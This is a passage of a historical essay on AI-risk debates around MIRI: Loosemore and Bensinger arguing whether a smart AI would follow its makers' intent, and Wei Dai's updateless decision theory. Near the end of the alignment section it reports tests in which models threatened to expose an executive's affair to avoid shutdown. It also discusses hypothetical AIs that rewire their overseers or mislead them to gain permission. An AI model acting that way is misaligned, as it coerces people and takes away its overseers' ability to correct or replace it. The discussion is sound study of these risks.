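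Muehlhauser also mentioned that Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, had seemed to think in November 2012 that general AI was at least a century away. Six months later, after working with Google's large computers, Ng was talking about decades. Muehlhauser acknowledged that Ng might have been more hopeful in public than in private.

### Yudkowsky's impatience, and what donors wanted to know

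Yudkowsky found the subject annoying. He wrote that asking about his chances was "all wasted motion" and a trap that forced him to look arrogant. He preferred to go ahead and let others argue about the probabilities afterwards. One commenter sympathised about looking arrogant, but pointed out that people choosing between several ways of reducing the risk from AI needed such estimates.

Shulman recalled that Yudkowsky had answered earlier questions about MIRI's chances by saying that he needed to believe in them to do productive work. Yudkowsky said he would never say this, and Muehlhauser did not remember it either. Shulman told them to ask Anna Salamon, who had been there. She wrote that Yudkowsky had never openly endorsed a false belief, but that he had avoided giving estimates and had said something to the effect that it would be hard to do focused research with a 1% chance of success.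 She and some others had taken this as a possible sign that he was protecting a belief from scrutiny, though she thought they might have misunderstood him.

Yudkowsky gave a serious reason for not relying on estimates. In his experience, successes came from opportunities that nobody had foreseen, and people found them by working directly on the hardest part of a problem. If he had turned to a safer project because the odds looked bad, he would never have noticed those opportunities. This is a sensible rule for someone who has already chosen a problem, but it is less helpful to a donor deciding whom to fund, because researchers on almost any difficult problem could say the same.

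Shulman asked Yudkowsky whether, if it were 1960, he would rather have ten clever people working on Friendly AI until 1980, or a billion dollars and a large movement starting in 1990, when general AI would be closer and better understood. Yudkowsky wanted both. He said this was why MIRI had diverted some resources to the Center for Applied Rationality, a group that taught reasoning skills, until it was running. Then he asked whether a third thing deserved money at that moment.

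Shulman had just spent a month in England with people in the effective altruism movement, who try to find the most useful ways of giving, and had a list of options they were considering. Some donors preferred organisations that advised people on careers or helped the movement grow. Others considered funding more research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, or supporting GiveWell's recommended charities so that GiveWell could grow and later investigate catastrophic risks. Another possibility was a fund that would invest the money until better opportunities appeared. Hurford had asked his question to compare MIRI with these options.

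Yudkowsky's tone changed at once. He said that his mind put this in "a completely different category", and asked Hurford and Shulman to always name a concrete choice that depended on the debate, because he would then be much less likely to dismiss their questions as useless. The request was reasonable and made the discussion more practical, although Shulman had named several such choices earlier in the conversation.

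Muehlhauser answered the list in detail. He thought building the movement and learning more about the risks were still the best things anyone could do about AI. He didn't want donors to wait, because once researchers had good evidence that a project was worthwhile, large funders tended to pay for it. He wrote that MIRI had plenty of people who could collect data on the speed of AI progress or the history of research spending, but no money to pay them.

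That raised the question of why MIRI was spending 2013 on mathematics. Muehlhauser said that mathematical problems attracted exceptionally able people better than strategy did, and that some of them later became interested in strategy too. He said many of the best people lost interest if they had no technical problems to work on. Paul Crowley, a forum user, thought these reasons were sound but called it a warning sign when people find new reasons for something they have already decided to do. Muehlhauser replied that much the same reasons had changed his mind in the first place. In the October conversation that Open Philanthropy transcribed, Muehlhauser explained that Yudkowsky was more confident than he was about how AI would develop. Muehlhauser considered a wider range of possibilities and had turned to technical research for somewhat different reasons.

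## Loosemore and Bensinger on whether a smart AI would follow its makers' intent

Richard Loosemore thought MIRI feared a machine that could never exist. In his view, an AI that drugged everyone because its makers had told it to make people happy would be too confused to take over the world. He taught mathematics and physics and had worked for years on AI and cognitive science. But he had been quarrelling with Yudkowsky since about 2005, and when he argued with MIRI's supporters, they still brought up that Yudkowsky had once banned him from a mailing list.

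### The ban of 2006

The list was SL4, which Yudkowsky ran for people interested in AI and the far future. In August 2006 the two men were arguing there about a well-known psychology experiment. Researchers describe Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and studied philosophy. They ask whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second answer, but it can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

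Loosemore thought that in ordinary conversation people would take the first answer to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Suppose Linda has a 5% chance of being a bank teller, and nine in ten bank tellers like her are feminists. The chance that she is a feminist bank teller is then 4.5%, which is less than 5% but more than the 0.5% chance that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. People who read the first answer Loosemore's way would therefore be right to think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller. Yudkowsky replied that this was an old hypothesis that experiments had ruled out many times. The next day, Loosemore reposted his side of their arguments as *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006), in at least nine parts.

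According to one LessWrong user, Yudkowsky concluded that someone who didn't know this research must be lying about being a cognitive scientist. He banned Loosemore and told the other members to stop discussing him. Loosemore said the ban came just after he had offered to accept any outside expert's verdict, and that Yudkowsky had quoted him out of context to make him look dishonest.

Former list members remembered the dispute differently. One said that Loosemore had disagreed often and undiplomatically but was obviously not a stupid troll, and that Yudkowsky had dismissed him as one instead of answering him. The same member recalled that the list went quiet for months and that many people moved to a new one started by Ben Goertzel. Another thought Yudkowsky had been basically right but the ban was disproportionate, since members had put up with worse from someone else for years. A third,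 who was 16 at the time, found it very hard to believe that Yudkowsky would lie. Hul-Gil, a forum user who read through the archive in 2012, concluded that Loosemore mostly knew what he was talking about but seemed somewhat dishonest, or at least extremely imprecise.

Even if Yudkowsky was right about Linda, he should have left the decision to somebody else, because he was one of the two people in the argument.

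### The charge of suppression

In a May 2012 comment on Karnofsky's essay about MIRI, Loosemore said the criticism did not go far enough. He said MIRI was obsessed with utility functions when a different way of motivating an AI might be much more stable. He also called MIRI a "cult-like community" that "ruthlessly suppressed" dissent. He said its supporters had attacked him for six years and that readers voted his comments down until they were practically invisible.

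A few weeks earlier, Loosemore had made a similar complaint on Facebook, writing that all his contributions to a LessWrong thread about consciousness had gone into the trash within a day of Yudkowsky joining it. Muehlhauser replied that nobody had deleted anything and that the software had only collapsed the comments, as it sometimes did with regular users' comments. Muehlhauser himself had strongly disagreed with Yudkowsky on the forum and received many upvotes. He also called Loosemore's complaint "misleading to the point of being dishonest" and linked to a message about the 2006 ban.

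Muehlhauser was right that this was not censorship in the usual sense. Karnofsky's essay had a very high score, even though it was far more damaging to MIRI than anything Loosemore wrote. Loosemore said this was because MIRI wanted Karnofsky's money, but most of the people voting did not work for MIRI. Still, Loosemore had some reason to complain. One user noticed that several of his first comments had been popular, and that at least one person seemed to have gone through and downvoted all his comments regardless of content. Muehlhauser also made the argument about Loosemore's character by mentioning the ban, and later wrote that he regretted raising the matter with him.

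Another user suggested that Loosemore post only his technical criticism from a new account under a false name, without mentioning his credentials or censorship. That would have been a good test of both the forum and the argument.

### Too confused to be dangerous

Later that year the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in the New Yorker that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximize human pleasure might put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical that the brain uses to signal reward. MIRI's own introduction to the subject had a similar example, in which a machine rewires people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore replied in an essay on what he called the fallacy of dumb superintelligence, for the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank. His argument was roughly this:

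1. An AI can only threaten humanity if it understands the world well enough to outwit people who try to stop it.
2. Much of that understanding is as subtle as knowing what people mean by happiness.
3. An AI that thinks a forced dopamine drip is what "maximize human pleasure" means has badly misunderstood happiness.
4. An AI this confused about happiness would be just as confused about other things, such as which end of a weapon to point at its enemy.
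5. It would therefore never become powerful enough to be dangerous.

The argument depends heavily on the third step. Loosemore has a good case for expecting other blunders if the AI chooses the drip because it misunderstood the instruction, but choosing the drip isn't evidence of confusion if the AI understands what people meant and is trying to achieve something else.

### A mind made of weak constraints

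Loosemore believed that MIRI's stories came from imagining only one kind of AI. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), a paper for a symposium of AI researchers, he called it "Canonical Logical AI". Such a system stores its knowledge and goals as statements made of symbols, each of which stands for something in the world, and uses a utility function to choose between possible futures.

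Loosemore preferred a design he called swarm relaxation. It would consist of a great many small elements, most of which would not represent anything in particular. Weak constraints would connect them, and each element would keep adjusting itself to satisfy as many constraints as it could until the system settled. The system's motives would work the same way, so no single badly written goal could decide what it did.

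Suppose a care home has two plans for making its residents happier. The AI rates each plan from 0 to 1 on how well it satisfies each of five constraints, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results.

| Constraint | Weight | Dopamine drip | Trips to a garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents feel pleasure | 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Residents agree to the plan | 2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Families approve | 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
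| Doctors consider it good care | 2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Residents can talk to visitors | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| **Total** | | **3.0** | **8.0** |

An AI that considered only pleasure would choose the drip, but with all five constraints it would choose the garden. One mistake wouldn't change this. If the AI wrongly believed that doctors approved of the drip, the drip's total would rise only to 5.0.

However, the total is itself a kind of utility function. Loosemore said that a swarm system would not calculate utilities explicitly, but many networks of this kind behave as though they were maximizing one overall number. The total also has the flaw that Hibbard admitted in his 2001 proposal, because a very powerful AI could alter people until residents, families and doctors all approved of the drip, which would then score 9.0. More constraints protect people from a single error, but not necessarily from an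 AI that can change what it is measuring.

Loosemore pointed out that nobody had built a logical AI with human abilities, while there were about seven billion swarm relaxation intelligences, by which he meant people. This is a reason to think such a system could be intelligent, but people are not reliably safe. In 2012 he had stressed that his kind of system only "might" be stable. By 2015 he wrote that it would be inherently stable, though nobody had built a complete one in the meantime. He was closer to the truth about how AI would develop, since today's language models are neural networks whose individual parts mostly have no clear meaning.

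### Bensinger's genie

Rob Bensinger answered the 2012 essay in a LessWrong post in September 2013, six months before MIRI announced him as a part-time writer. He imagined summoning a superintelligent genie and wishing for his values to be fulfilled, with horrible results. The genie is smart enough to understand the wish and powerful enough to grant it, and nobody has made it hate him, but it may understand him perfectly and not care. Muehlhauser had made the same point to Hibbard.

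Bensinger then compared three ways of giving an AI the right goal:

- **Route A:** Work out in general how sentences get their meaning, and build an AI that does what its instructions really mean. Then tell it to satisfy people's preferences.
- **Route B:** Work out in general what a preference is, and program the AI directly to discover people's preferences and satisfy them.
- **Route C:** Work out what people's preferences are, and write them into the program.

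Route B is indirect normativity, and Bensinger called route A "indirect indirect normativity" because the AI has to interpret an instruction before it can look for anyone's preferences. He thought route A might well be the hardest. The problem of meaning could turn out to be thousands of separate problems, and programmers might have to understand human values before they could solve it. Even an AI that understood a command might carry it out in a way that ignored what the speaker had taken for granted.

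His most important objection was about time. A seed AI can't use the understanding that its successor will have:

1. The programmers write the seed AI's goal when neither they nor the seed AI fully understand human values.
2. The seed AI improves itself, and judges each change by that goal.
3. It becomes a superintelligence that knows exactly what the programmers meant, and how their goal differs from it.
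4. It keeps the goal anyway, because nothing in the goal tells it to do what they meant.

It doesn't help to add an instruction to become Friendly once the AI is clever enough to know what that means. Programmers would have to write this instruction in code too, and if their description of "Friendly" was slightly wrong, the AI would turn itself into something slightly different. Bensinger agreed that finding code that made an AI truly care about its programmers' intentions would solve the problem, but he denied that this was a way to avoid solving it.

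This is a convincing answer to the third step of Loosemore's argument. But Bensinger also based his objection to route A on a prediction that the seed AI might be too simple to understand an English sentence when its makers had to fix its goal. If AIs learned to understand people before they became dangerous, programmers might be able to use that understanding.

### Answers to claims nobody had made

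Loosemore complained that Bensinger had answered the wrong argument. He said he had never claimed that an AI too dumb to understand "be friendly" was too dumb to be dangerous, or that anyone should just give an AI its goal in English. Phil Goetz, a forum user with experience building AI systems, had also thought Loosemore was recommending goals in English, and he liked the idea. Goetz thought that a formal goal with one mistake in it could be catastrophic, while an AI that followed spoken instructions would at worst be overprotective. Bensinger replied that the AI would still have to turn the English into an internal goal, so using English only added another step that could go wrong.

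Loosemore asked why MIRI expected an AI to be hopelessly inconsistent about happiness but brilliant at everything else. He proposed that the AI's goal require it, before acting, to compare its plan with the programmers' own description of what they wanted, and to shut down for adjustment if the two didn't match.

One commenter compared this with sending a robot to fetch a banana from behind some guards. A weak robot might talk to the guards or pay them, but one with a plasma cannon may shoot them instead. The change would horrify people, even though the robot's goal was always to get the banana and it had only found a faster way. The commenter also doubted the check, because someone would have to tell the AI which mismatches matter to people. A check that was too strict would shut the AI down whenever it tried anything new, and one that was too loose would miss a disaster.

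Loosemore told another commenter that the AI would not try to get around the check, because checking would be part of its goal. The commenter replied that this assumed the programmers had already given it the right goal, which was the hard part. Their real disagreement, by then clear, was that Loosemore was asking whether an AI that sincerely wanted people to be happy could choose the drip, while MIRI's supporters were asking how anyone would make it want that.

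Yudkowsky joined the thread and called Loosemore a "permanent idiot". Readers voted down comments by both men. Loosemore said he had laughed until he cried, and continued the argument on Bensinger's blog. One reader who followed it there criticised Yudkowsky's insult, but also noticed that Loosemore kept telling Bensinger he had missed the point without ever trying to restate Bensinger's argument. The reader suggested that Bensinger might understand Loosemore perfectly well and still disagree with him.

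### The doctrine of logical infallibility

Loosemore did not soften his tone much in a 2014 version of his paper for IEET, where he wrote that demolishing MIRI's scenarios was easy and that people should have rejected them long ago. He posted a revised version on LessWrong in May 2015. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he argued that the scenarios all assume a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". An AI that follows this doctrine can't consider that its reasoning may have gone wrong, however much evidence people show it.

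Loosemore thought the doctrine contradicted what any intelligent machine would know about itself. Such a machine's concepts have blurred edges, its probabilities contain errors, and it often has to stop searching before it has considered everything. It would know that it makes mistakes and yet have to act as if it didn't. Loosemore expected this contradiction to cripple the AI long before it became superintelligent, or else to make it redesign itself as a swarm system. In 2014 he wrote that the redesign would make the AI safe, but in 2015 he wrote only that the AI would "(probably)" be safer.

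Loosemore also attacked Yudkowsky's example of an AI that wanted to maximize its programmers' satisfaction with its code and might do so by rewiring their brains. He asked why an AI that had to check with its programmers before acting would rewire them before asking. That is a good question about an AI with such a rule, but Yudkowsky had described a different AI, which wanted satisfied programmers and would get them by rewiring. Loosemore also accused him of assuming that an AI must value efficiency above everything else, which the example doesn't require.

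Loosemore's rule is the better design, but the AI's makers would still have to define what counts as asking, since an AI can get permission by describing its plan misleadingly.

Several readers told Loosemore that MIRI did not believe in the doctrine. One used the name B001 for the definition of benevolence the programmers had written. The AI may correctly conclude that they would have preferred another definition, B002, but it is programmed to maximize B001, and switching to B002 would produce less B001. The AI can therefore revise all its beliefs when people protest and still carry on. Another reader suggested that Loosemore was talking about "goal infallibility", because an AI can doubt its conclusions without ever treating its final goal as a mistake.

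Loosemore replied that the doctrine was his label for behaviour that MIRI's people had plainly described. He added that Steve Omohundro, whose work on the basic drives of AI he had criticised, had accepted at the 2014 symposium that the doctrine was implicit in their theories. A commenter pointed out that Loosemore was using the label both for an AI that does something stupid because it is sure it is right and for one that sees the action is stupid but cannot stop. Loosemore said he meant the second. When asked, he agreed that MIRI did not think the danger came from AIs that believe themselves infallible.

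This greatly weakened Loosemore's case, because an AI can know that it makes mistakes and still pursue a goal its makers regret without contradicting itself. Loosemore still argued that such a planner would behave too erratically to ever learn enough to outsmart people. He may have been right about some designs, but that is an engineering prediction and doesn't show that the AI's beliefs are contradictory.

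The same commenter made a better case against MIRI than Loosemore had, arguing that an AI will ignore what it learns about its makers' wishes only if they have separated its goals from its knowledge. Programmers could build an AI like that, the commenter said, just as they could build a car whose wheels fall off when the driver presses a button, but they would have no reason to. Another reader answered that if an AI can change its goals, some process determines how, and the programmers then have to get that process right. Both points seem correct. Connecting goals to knowledge gives an AI a way to correct mistakes, but only if the connection works as intended.

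When someone asked Loosemore what final goal he would choose, he suggested a long, "vague and generous" statement that warned the AI not to go to extremes. The questioner thought this came close to telling the AI to "do it right". Loosemore then said he would rather give up final goals altogether and rely on a large number of constraints.

In the comments on the LessWrong version of *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore called most of the replies constructive and said they had given him ideas for at least two more papers. He had also lost a net 13 karma in a couple of days.

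### What MIRI had meant, seen from 2023

The question came up again when language models turned out to be good at understanding what people want. Critics of MIRI went back to Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In it, someone uses an imaginary time machine, the Outcome Pump, to get their elderly mother out of a burning building. The machine resets time until the future matches a description. It also avoids any future in which the user presses a button to show they regret the wish. The user reaches for the button, but a burning beam falls and kills them first. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe with a powerful genie of this kind.

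One reader wrote that the essay had not aged well, because InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, would try to give users what they wanted rather than some perverse alternative, as long as it could do so in text. Another reader returned to Bensinger's post and mentioned "constitutional AI", an Anthropic method in which a model criticises its own answers using written principles and learns from the corrected answers. The method is quite similar to route A, because the model's understanding of English helps shape its behaviour.

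Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, made a more careful argument in 2023. He agreed that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values, and had always said that making an AI care about them was a separate problem. But he remembered MIRI also saying that it would be very hard to specify those values, meaning to produce something people could use to tell good outcomes from bad ones. GPT-4, which was far from superintelligent, could already tell them apart about as well as most people. Barnett thought MIRI's researchers should therefore conclude that alignment was somewhat easier than they had expected, though not solved.

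Yudkowsky answered that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into the AI's model of the world, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. Bensinger said that people often misunderstood MIRI's case as depending on AIs being bad at language, and that MIRI had been saying the opposite for more than fifteen years.

Bensinger's 2013 post supports both sides. Bensinger plainly says in it that a superintelligence would understand human values and might not care, so anyone who claims that MIRI overlooked this is wrong. But the first problem he lists with route A is the difficulty of getting a seed AI to understand instructions, and that has turned out to be much easier than it looked. Barnett's point seems fair, though it doesn't go as far as some of MIRI's critics would like, because a system that searched hard for outcomes that GPT-4 rated highly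 might find ones that merely fooled GPT-4.

In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the old essay saying that people were misrepresenting it. He wrote that the Outcome Pump was not an AI, and that the essay was about how complicated human values are, not what an AI could understand. One reader objected that the essay also discusses intelligent genies, and that the only such genie Yudkowsky expected to meet in reality was an AI. The reader was right that the essay is a parable about AI, but Yudkowsky could still say that its lesson was about what people have to put into a goal.

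Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated MIRI's view in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that training gives an AI drives its developers did not choose, and that the AI's understanding of what the developers wanted will not change those drives. In tests Anthropic published the same year, models from several companies threatened to reveal an executive's affair to stop him from shutting them down. Some wrote in their reasoning that this was unethical and did it anyway. The testers had deliberately left them few other ways to avoid being replaced, but these models were much more like Bensinger's genie than like the confused machine Loosemore thought MIRI was describing.

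## Wei Dai and MIRI on decision theory

Wei Dai probably influenced MIRI's mathematics more than any other outsider did. In August 2009 he posted a proposal on LessWrong that became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Six months later he revised it so that an agent chooses a whole policy instead of a single action. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein named policy selection as one of two recent insights that pointed to promising research.

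A decision theory is a rule for choosing the best action. To compare actions, MIRI's ideal agent must know what would happen if it took each one. This is fairly easy for a driver choosing a route, but much harder when somebody has predicted what the agent will do, as people might if they could read an AI's code.

### Predictors and copies

The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that one, and left it empty otherwise.

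An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its action will cause. It can no longer change what is in the closed box, so it takes both boxes and usually leaves with $1,000. An agent that follows evidential decision theory treats its action as evidence about the world. It takes only the closed box, because doing so is good evidence that the million is inside. The weakness of this approach is that the agent will also pay for good news about things its action does not affect.

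Yudkowsky wanted a theory that would win the million without this weakness. His timeless decision theory (TDT), as summarised in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009), has an agent choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it carries out. The predictor has in effect worked out the same computation, so the agent's decision also settles the prediction.

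Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) also applied this to the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose a causal agent plays against an exact copy of itself and thinks the copy will cooperate with probability *p*. It expects 2*p* from cooperating and 2*p* + 1 from defecting, so it defects. The copy does the same, and each gets 1. A timeless agent knows that it and its copy must make the same choice, so it compares the 2 points it would get if both cooperate with the 1 it would get if both defect, and cooperates.

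In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai wrote that there seemed little hope of Yudkowsky publishing his theory, TDT, soon, so he had combined ideas from the forum with a few of his own. He then asked why Yudkowsky had never mentioned that TDT was mainly about uncertainty over logical facts, which would have saved people a lot of guessing. Yudkowsky replied with his summary of TDT within a week of Dai's proposal.

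### A request for $100

TDT had trouble with a problem that another forum member had posted that March. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes an honest and very accurate predictor called Omega, which tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays $10,000, but only to someone it predicts would have paid on tails. In the problem, the coin has landed tails, and Omega will never come back.

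A UDT agent, in the revised version, decides as follows:

1. It lists every possible policy, meaning every rule that assigns an action to each observation it might make.
2. For each policy, it works out what would happen in every possible world if its program followed that policy.
3. It multiplies the utility of each result by the probability that world had before the agent observed anything, and adds up the products.
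4. It picks the policy with the highest total, and only then looks at its actual observation to see which action the policy prescribes.

Only the response to tails matters here, so there are two policies to compare.

| Policy | Result on tails | Result on heads | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

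The UDT agent pays. An agent that updates on seeing tails gives heads a probability of zero, so it compares losing $100 with losing nothing and refuses. A TDT agent also updates before it decides, so it refuses too, even though it would gladly have promised the money before the toss. Yudkowsky had admitted that he had no general theory that would tell an agent to pay.

Many readers thought paying was absurd, since the money buys nothing in the agent's actual world. One commenter offered a more familiar version. A lottery van comes to your house while you are out, with two tickets left at $100 each, one of which will win $10,000. Your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Most people would probably pay Bob back. But someone else pointed out that you will go on living near Bob, so you have an ordinary reason to pay him that you don't have with Omega.

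Another commenter invented "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If *p* is the chance of meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* the chance of meeting Omega, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*. Paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. Others answered that someone who has just met Omega has no reason to believe in No-mega, but a UDT agent has to use the probabilities it had before it met anyone. The theory therefore depends heavily on those initial probabilities, and it doesn't specify how to choose them.

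### Who thought of it

Yudkowsky congratulated Dai in the comments for possibly solving one of his open problems. He thought there might be an argument that forced people to accept the theory, though he called its consequences "a huge bullet to bite". In his example, someone wakes up in a red room after a coin toss. If the coin landed tails, this is the only person, and if it landed heads, there is one copy in a red room and an astronomically large number in green rooms. The person might conclude that the coin almost certainly landed tails, because on heads they would probably have woken up in a green room. A UDT agent would act as if the chance of tails were still 50%.

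Dai replied that Nesov deserved the credit for not updating, and that he himself had only understood the idea and made it easier to follow. Nesov had been recommending it for months, and thought it was just the ordinary expected utility calculation applied to a whole strategy instead of one decision. Gary Drescher, an AI researcher, noted that his 2006 book *Good and Real* contained a similar problem with a similar answer. Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* records that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had blogged in 2007 about related work by Joshua Von Korff, who also reinvented the mugging.

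Dai understated his own contribution. He described the agent as a program S that receives an input X and returns an output Y. The world is a larger program that runs S inside it, and the agent works out how that larger program would run for each output S might return. Omega's prediction is then another place where S's output makes a difference, so the theory needs no special rule for predictors. The theory was also precise enough for other people to find mistakes in it.

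Dai named two problems he had not solved. An agent can't work out every consequence of its own code, so he gave it a "mathematical intuition" that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements the agent hasn't proved, but he didn't know how to build one. He also didn't know how to translate what people want from the physical world into preferences about programs.

### The mistake in the first version

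Dai himself found the main mistake in the 2009 version, in which the agent looks only for the best output for the input it has actually received. He had assumed that this would always produce the best policy, but in February 2010 he published a counterexample, which he restated in *UDT2 and against UD+ASSA*, a collection of his old emails. In the counterexample, Omega copies an agent and tells one copy that its number is 1 and the other that its number is 2. Each has to choose A or B without talking to the other. They get $10 each if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option.

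Two of the four policies, "A for 1 and B for 2" and "B for 1 and A for 2", earn $20 in total, and the other two earn nothing. Under the first version, the copy with number 1 considers only what to do on seeing a 1. Whether A is a good choice depends on what the program does on seeing a 2, and the copy has no reason to expect one answer more than the other, so both copies may easily choose A.

In the revised version, UDT 1.1, both copies compare the four policies without using their numbers. Because they run the same program, they break the tie between the two best policies in the same way, for instance by taking whichever comes first on the list. Each copy then looks at its number and takes the action that the policy gives for it. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the calculation as EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) · U(*E*). Here *f* is a policy, *E* is a possible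 history of the world, and M(*f*, *E*) is the probability that the agent's mathematical intuition assigns to that history if the agent follows *f*. The agent finds the *f* with the highest EU(*f*) without looking at its input, then applies it to the input.

One forum member argued that the first version could win this game too. Its designer could build the mathematical intuition so that copy 1 expects copy 2 to choose B, and copy 2 expects copy 1 to choose A. This works, but the designer has to solve the game first and put the answer into the agent, whereas the revised version finds the answer itself.

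An agent using the first version can also settle for too little. In an example from LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an agent sees a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. Under the first version, the agent may take $10 because it expects that it would have done the same after the other result, while under UDT 1.1 it always takes $20.

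The revision makes the calculation far longer. Two actions and ten possible observations give 2^10 = 1,024 policies, and a hundred observations give about 10^30. Dai and MIRI accepted this because they wanted to define the best decision before looking for a practical way to approximate it.

### Copies, and universes no program could run

In June 2012 Dai posted a list of the problems that had motivated UDT. He later recalled that his original reason for not updating was anthropic reasoning, which concerns what people can infer from their own existence or from how many copies of them there might be.

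His emails include an example from 2007. A mad scientist has uploaded a prisoner's mind to a computer and will support the prisoner's family if the prisoner correctly guesses whether a ten-sided die landed on 0. If it did, he makes 90 extra copies of the prisoner before asking, and all 91 must give the same answer. A prisoner who thinks of themselves as a randomly chosen copy might put the chance of a 0 at 91% and guess that the die landed on it. But that guess supports the family in only one case out of ten, while guessing that it did not supports them in nine. Dai concluded that the prisoner should ignore the number of copies and consider only what happens to the family, which is what an agent does under UDT.

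In the same emails, Dai doubted Solomonoff induction, a common way of choosing starting probabilities. AIXI uses it to weigh possible programs, giving shorter ones more weight. Because it considers only programs, it rules out from the start any universe that no program could compute. Dai feared that an AI built this way could never accept that it lived in such a universe, whatever it observed. He returned to Solomonoff induction on LessWrong in 2012.

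In 2009, Dai proposed giving the agent preferences about all mathematical structures, including those that no program can compute. This avoids assuming that the universe is computable, but someone would then have to say what people want from all of mathematics, which seems much harder than saying what they want from one universe.

### What would follow from a false statement

The hardest part of UDT is step 2, where the agent works out what would happen if its program followed each policy. A program always gives the same output for the same input. If it returns A, then "it returns B" is a false mathematical statement, like "7 is even", and it isn't obvious what would follow if it were true. MIRI's researchers called such questions logical counterfactuals.

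A choice between $5 and $10 shows how this can go wrong. Suppose an agent looks for proofs about what each action would earn, and finds a proof of "if I take the $10, I get nothing". It then takes the $5, which is the worse choice, even though it believes nothing false. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, and the agent did not take the $10.

One partial remedy on the forum was called "playing chicken with the universe." The agent first looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action. If its logic is consistent, the agent can then never prove in advance what it will do, so it can't use such a proof to dismiss the $10.

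Using probabilities instead of proofs does not remove the difficulty. If an agent is certain that it won't take an action, the probability of any result given that action is undefined, because the formula divides by zero. Soares and Fallenstein considered an agent that is almost certain it won't take the better of two actions, because it would do so only if a cosmic ray struck its hardware. When the agent evaluates that action, it therefore assumes that its hardware is damaged, which makes the better action look like the worse one.

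Dai and MIRI preferred different solutions. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares published functional decision theory (FDT), which combines ideas from TDT and UDT. FDT represents the world as a diagram of what depends on what, in which one point stands for the output of the agent's algorithm. The agent sets this point to each possible output in turn and traces the effects, including those on predictors and copies of itself. According to Soares, as quoted on LessWrong, Dai did not endorse these diagrams and still wanted a solution that used ordinary conditional probabilities. Under that approach, an agent would treat its own output as a mathematical fact it doesn't yet know, like a distant digit of π, and work out what else is likely if the output is A.

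Neither method was complete. FDT still needed someone to draw the diagram and decide, for example, whether a predictor with slightly different code depends on the agent's algorithm. Dai's method still needed probabilities that give sensible answers about actions the agent will almost certainly not take.

Nesov, Vladimir Slepnev and others also discussed a mugging in which Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin. Before calculating the digit, an agent might give it an even chance of being odd and agree to pay. Once it has calculated the digit, it knows that the digit could never have been anything else. To act on its earlier probabilities, it has to ignore mathematics it has proved, and nobody had a good rule for how much to ignore. Slepnev wrote up notes on this from a MIRI workshop in September 2013. Some of the same work on proofs led to MIRI's paper about programs that cooperate after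 reading each other's code.

### Agents that think for too long

Drescher found another problem in April 2010, on a private mailing list about decision theory, and Slepnev published it on LessWrong a year later. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has much more computing power than the predictor, so it can simulate the predictor and learn the prediction. Taking both boxes then earns $1,000 more whatever the prediction was, so the agent takes both. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can foresee that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the closed box empty, and the agent misses the million dollars it could have won if it had stopped thinking earlier.

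Dai devised a similar case, in which Omega simulates the agent for 10^100 steps and fills the closed box only if the agent decides within that time to take only that box. The real agent has 10^200 steps. If it uses them all before deciding, it gets almost nothing, so the time it takes to decide can matter as much as its choice.

In 2011 Dai proposed UDT2 to the same mailing list. A UDT2 agent pauses at regular intervals to consider turning itself into another program, so it chooses both a program and a time to stop thinking. He illustrated this with a prisoner's dilemma in which agent B has vastly more computing time than agent A. B may work out what A will do and then defect. But A can turn itself into a program early on that simulates both original agents and cooperates only if both have turned into this program within a time limit. When B works this out, it does best by becoming that program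 too.

Dai did not know how to define UDT2 precisely, and he was not very happy with it when he reposted the idea years later. In November 2016 he commented on a new post on MIRI's technical forum that its idea seemed the "obvious" next step and that he had proposed something similar in 2011. By then Slepnev had also described the idea in his workshop notes, and Dai had described it in a LessWrong comment. Dai had been posting his ideas to mailing lists since 1994, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. The lists helped a small group work quickly, but someone who joined the field later could easily spend time on a problem without knowing how far Dai had got with it.

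### MIRI's credit and MIRI's reasons

MIRI was fairly open about Dai's influence on its work. Its November 2014 research guide and its later introduction to the field, *Embedded Agency*, both link to his 2009 post, and MIRI sent him drafts of its papers to review. Dai described FDT as MIRI's variant of UDT.

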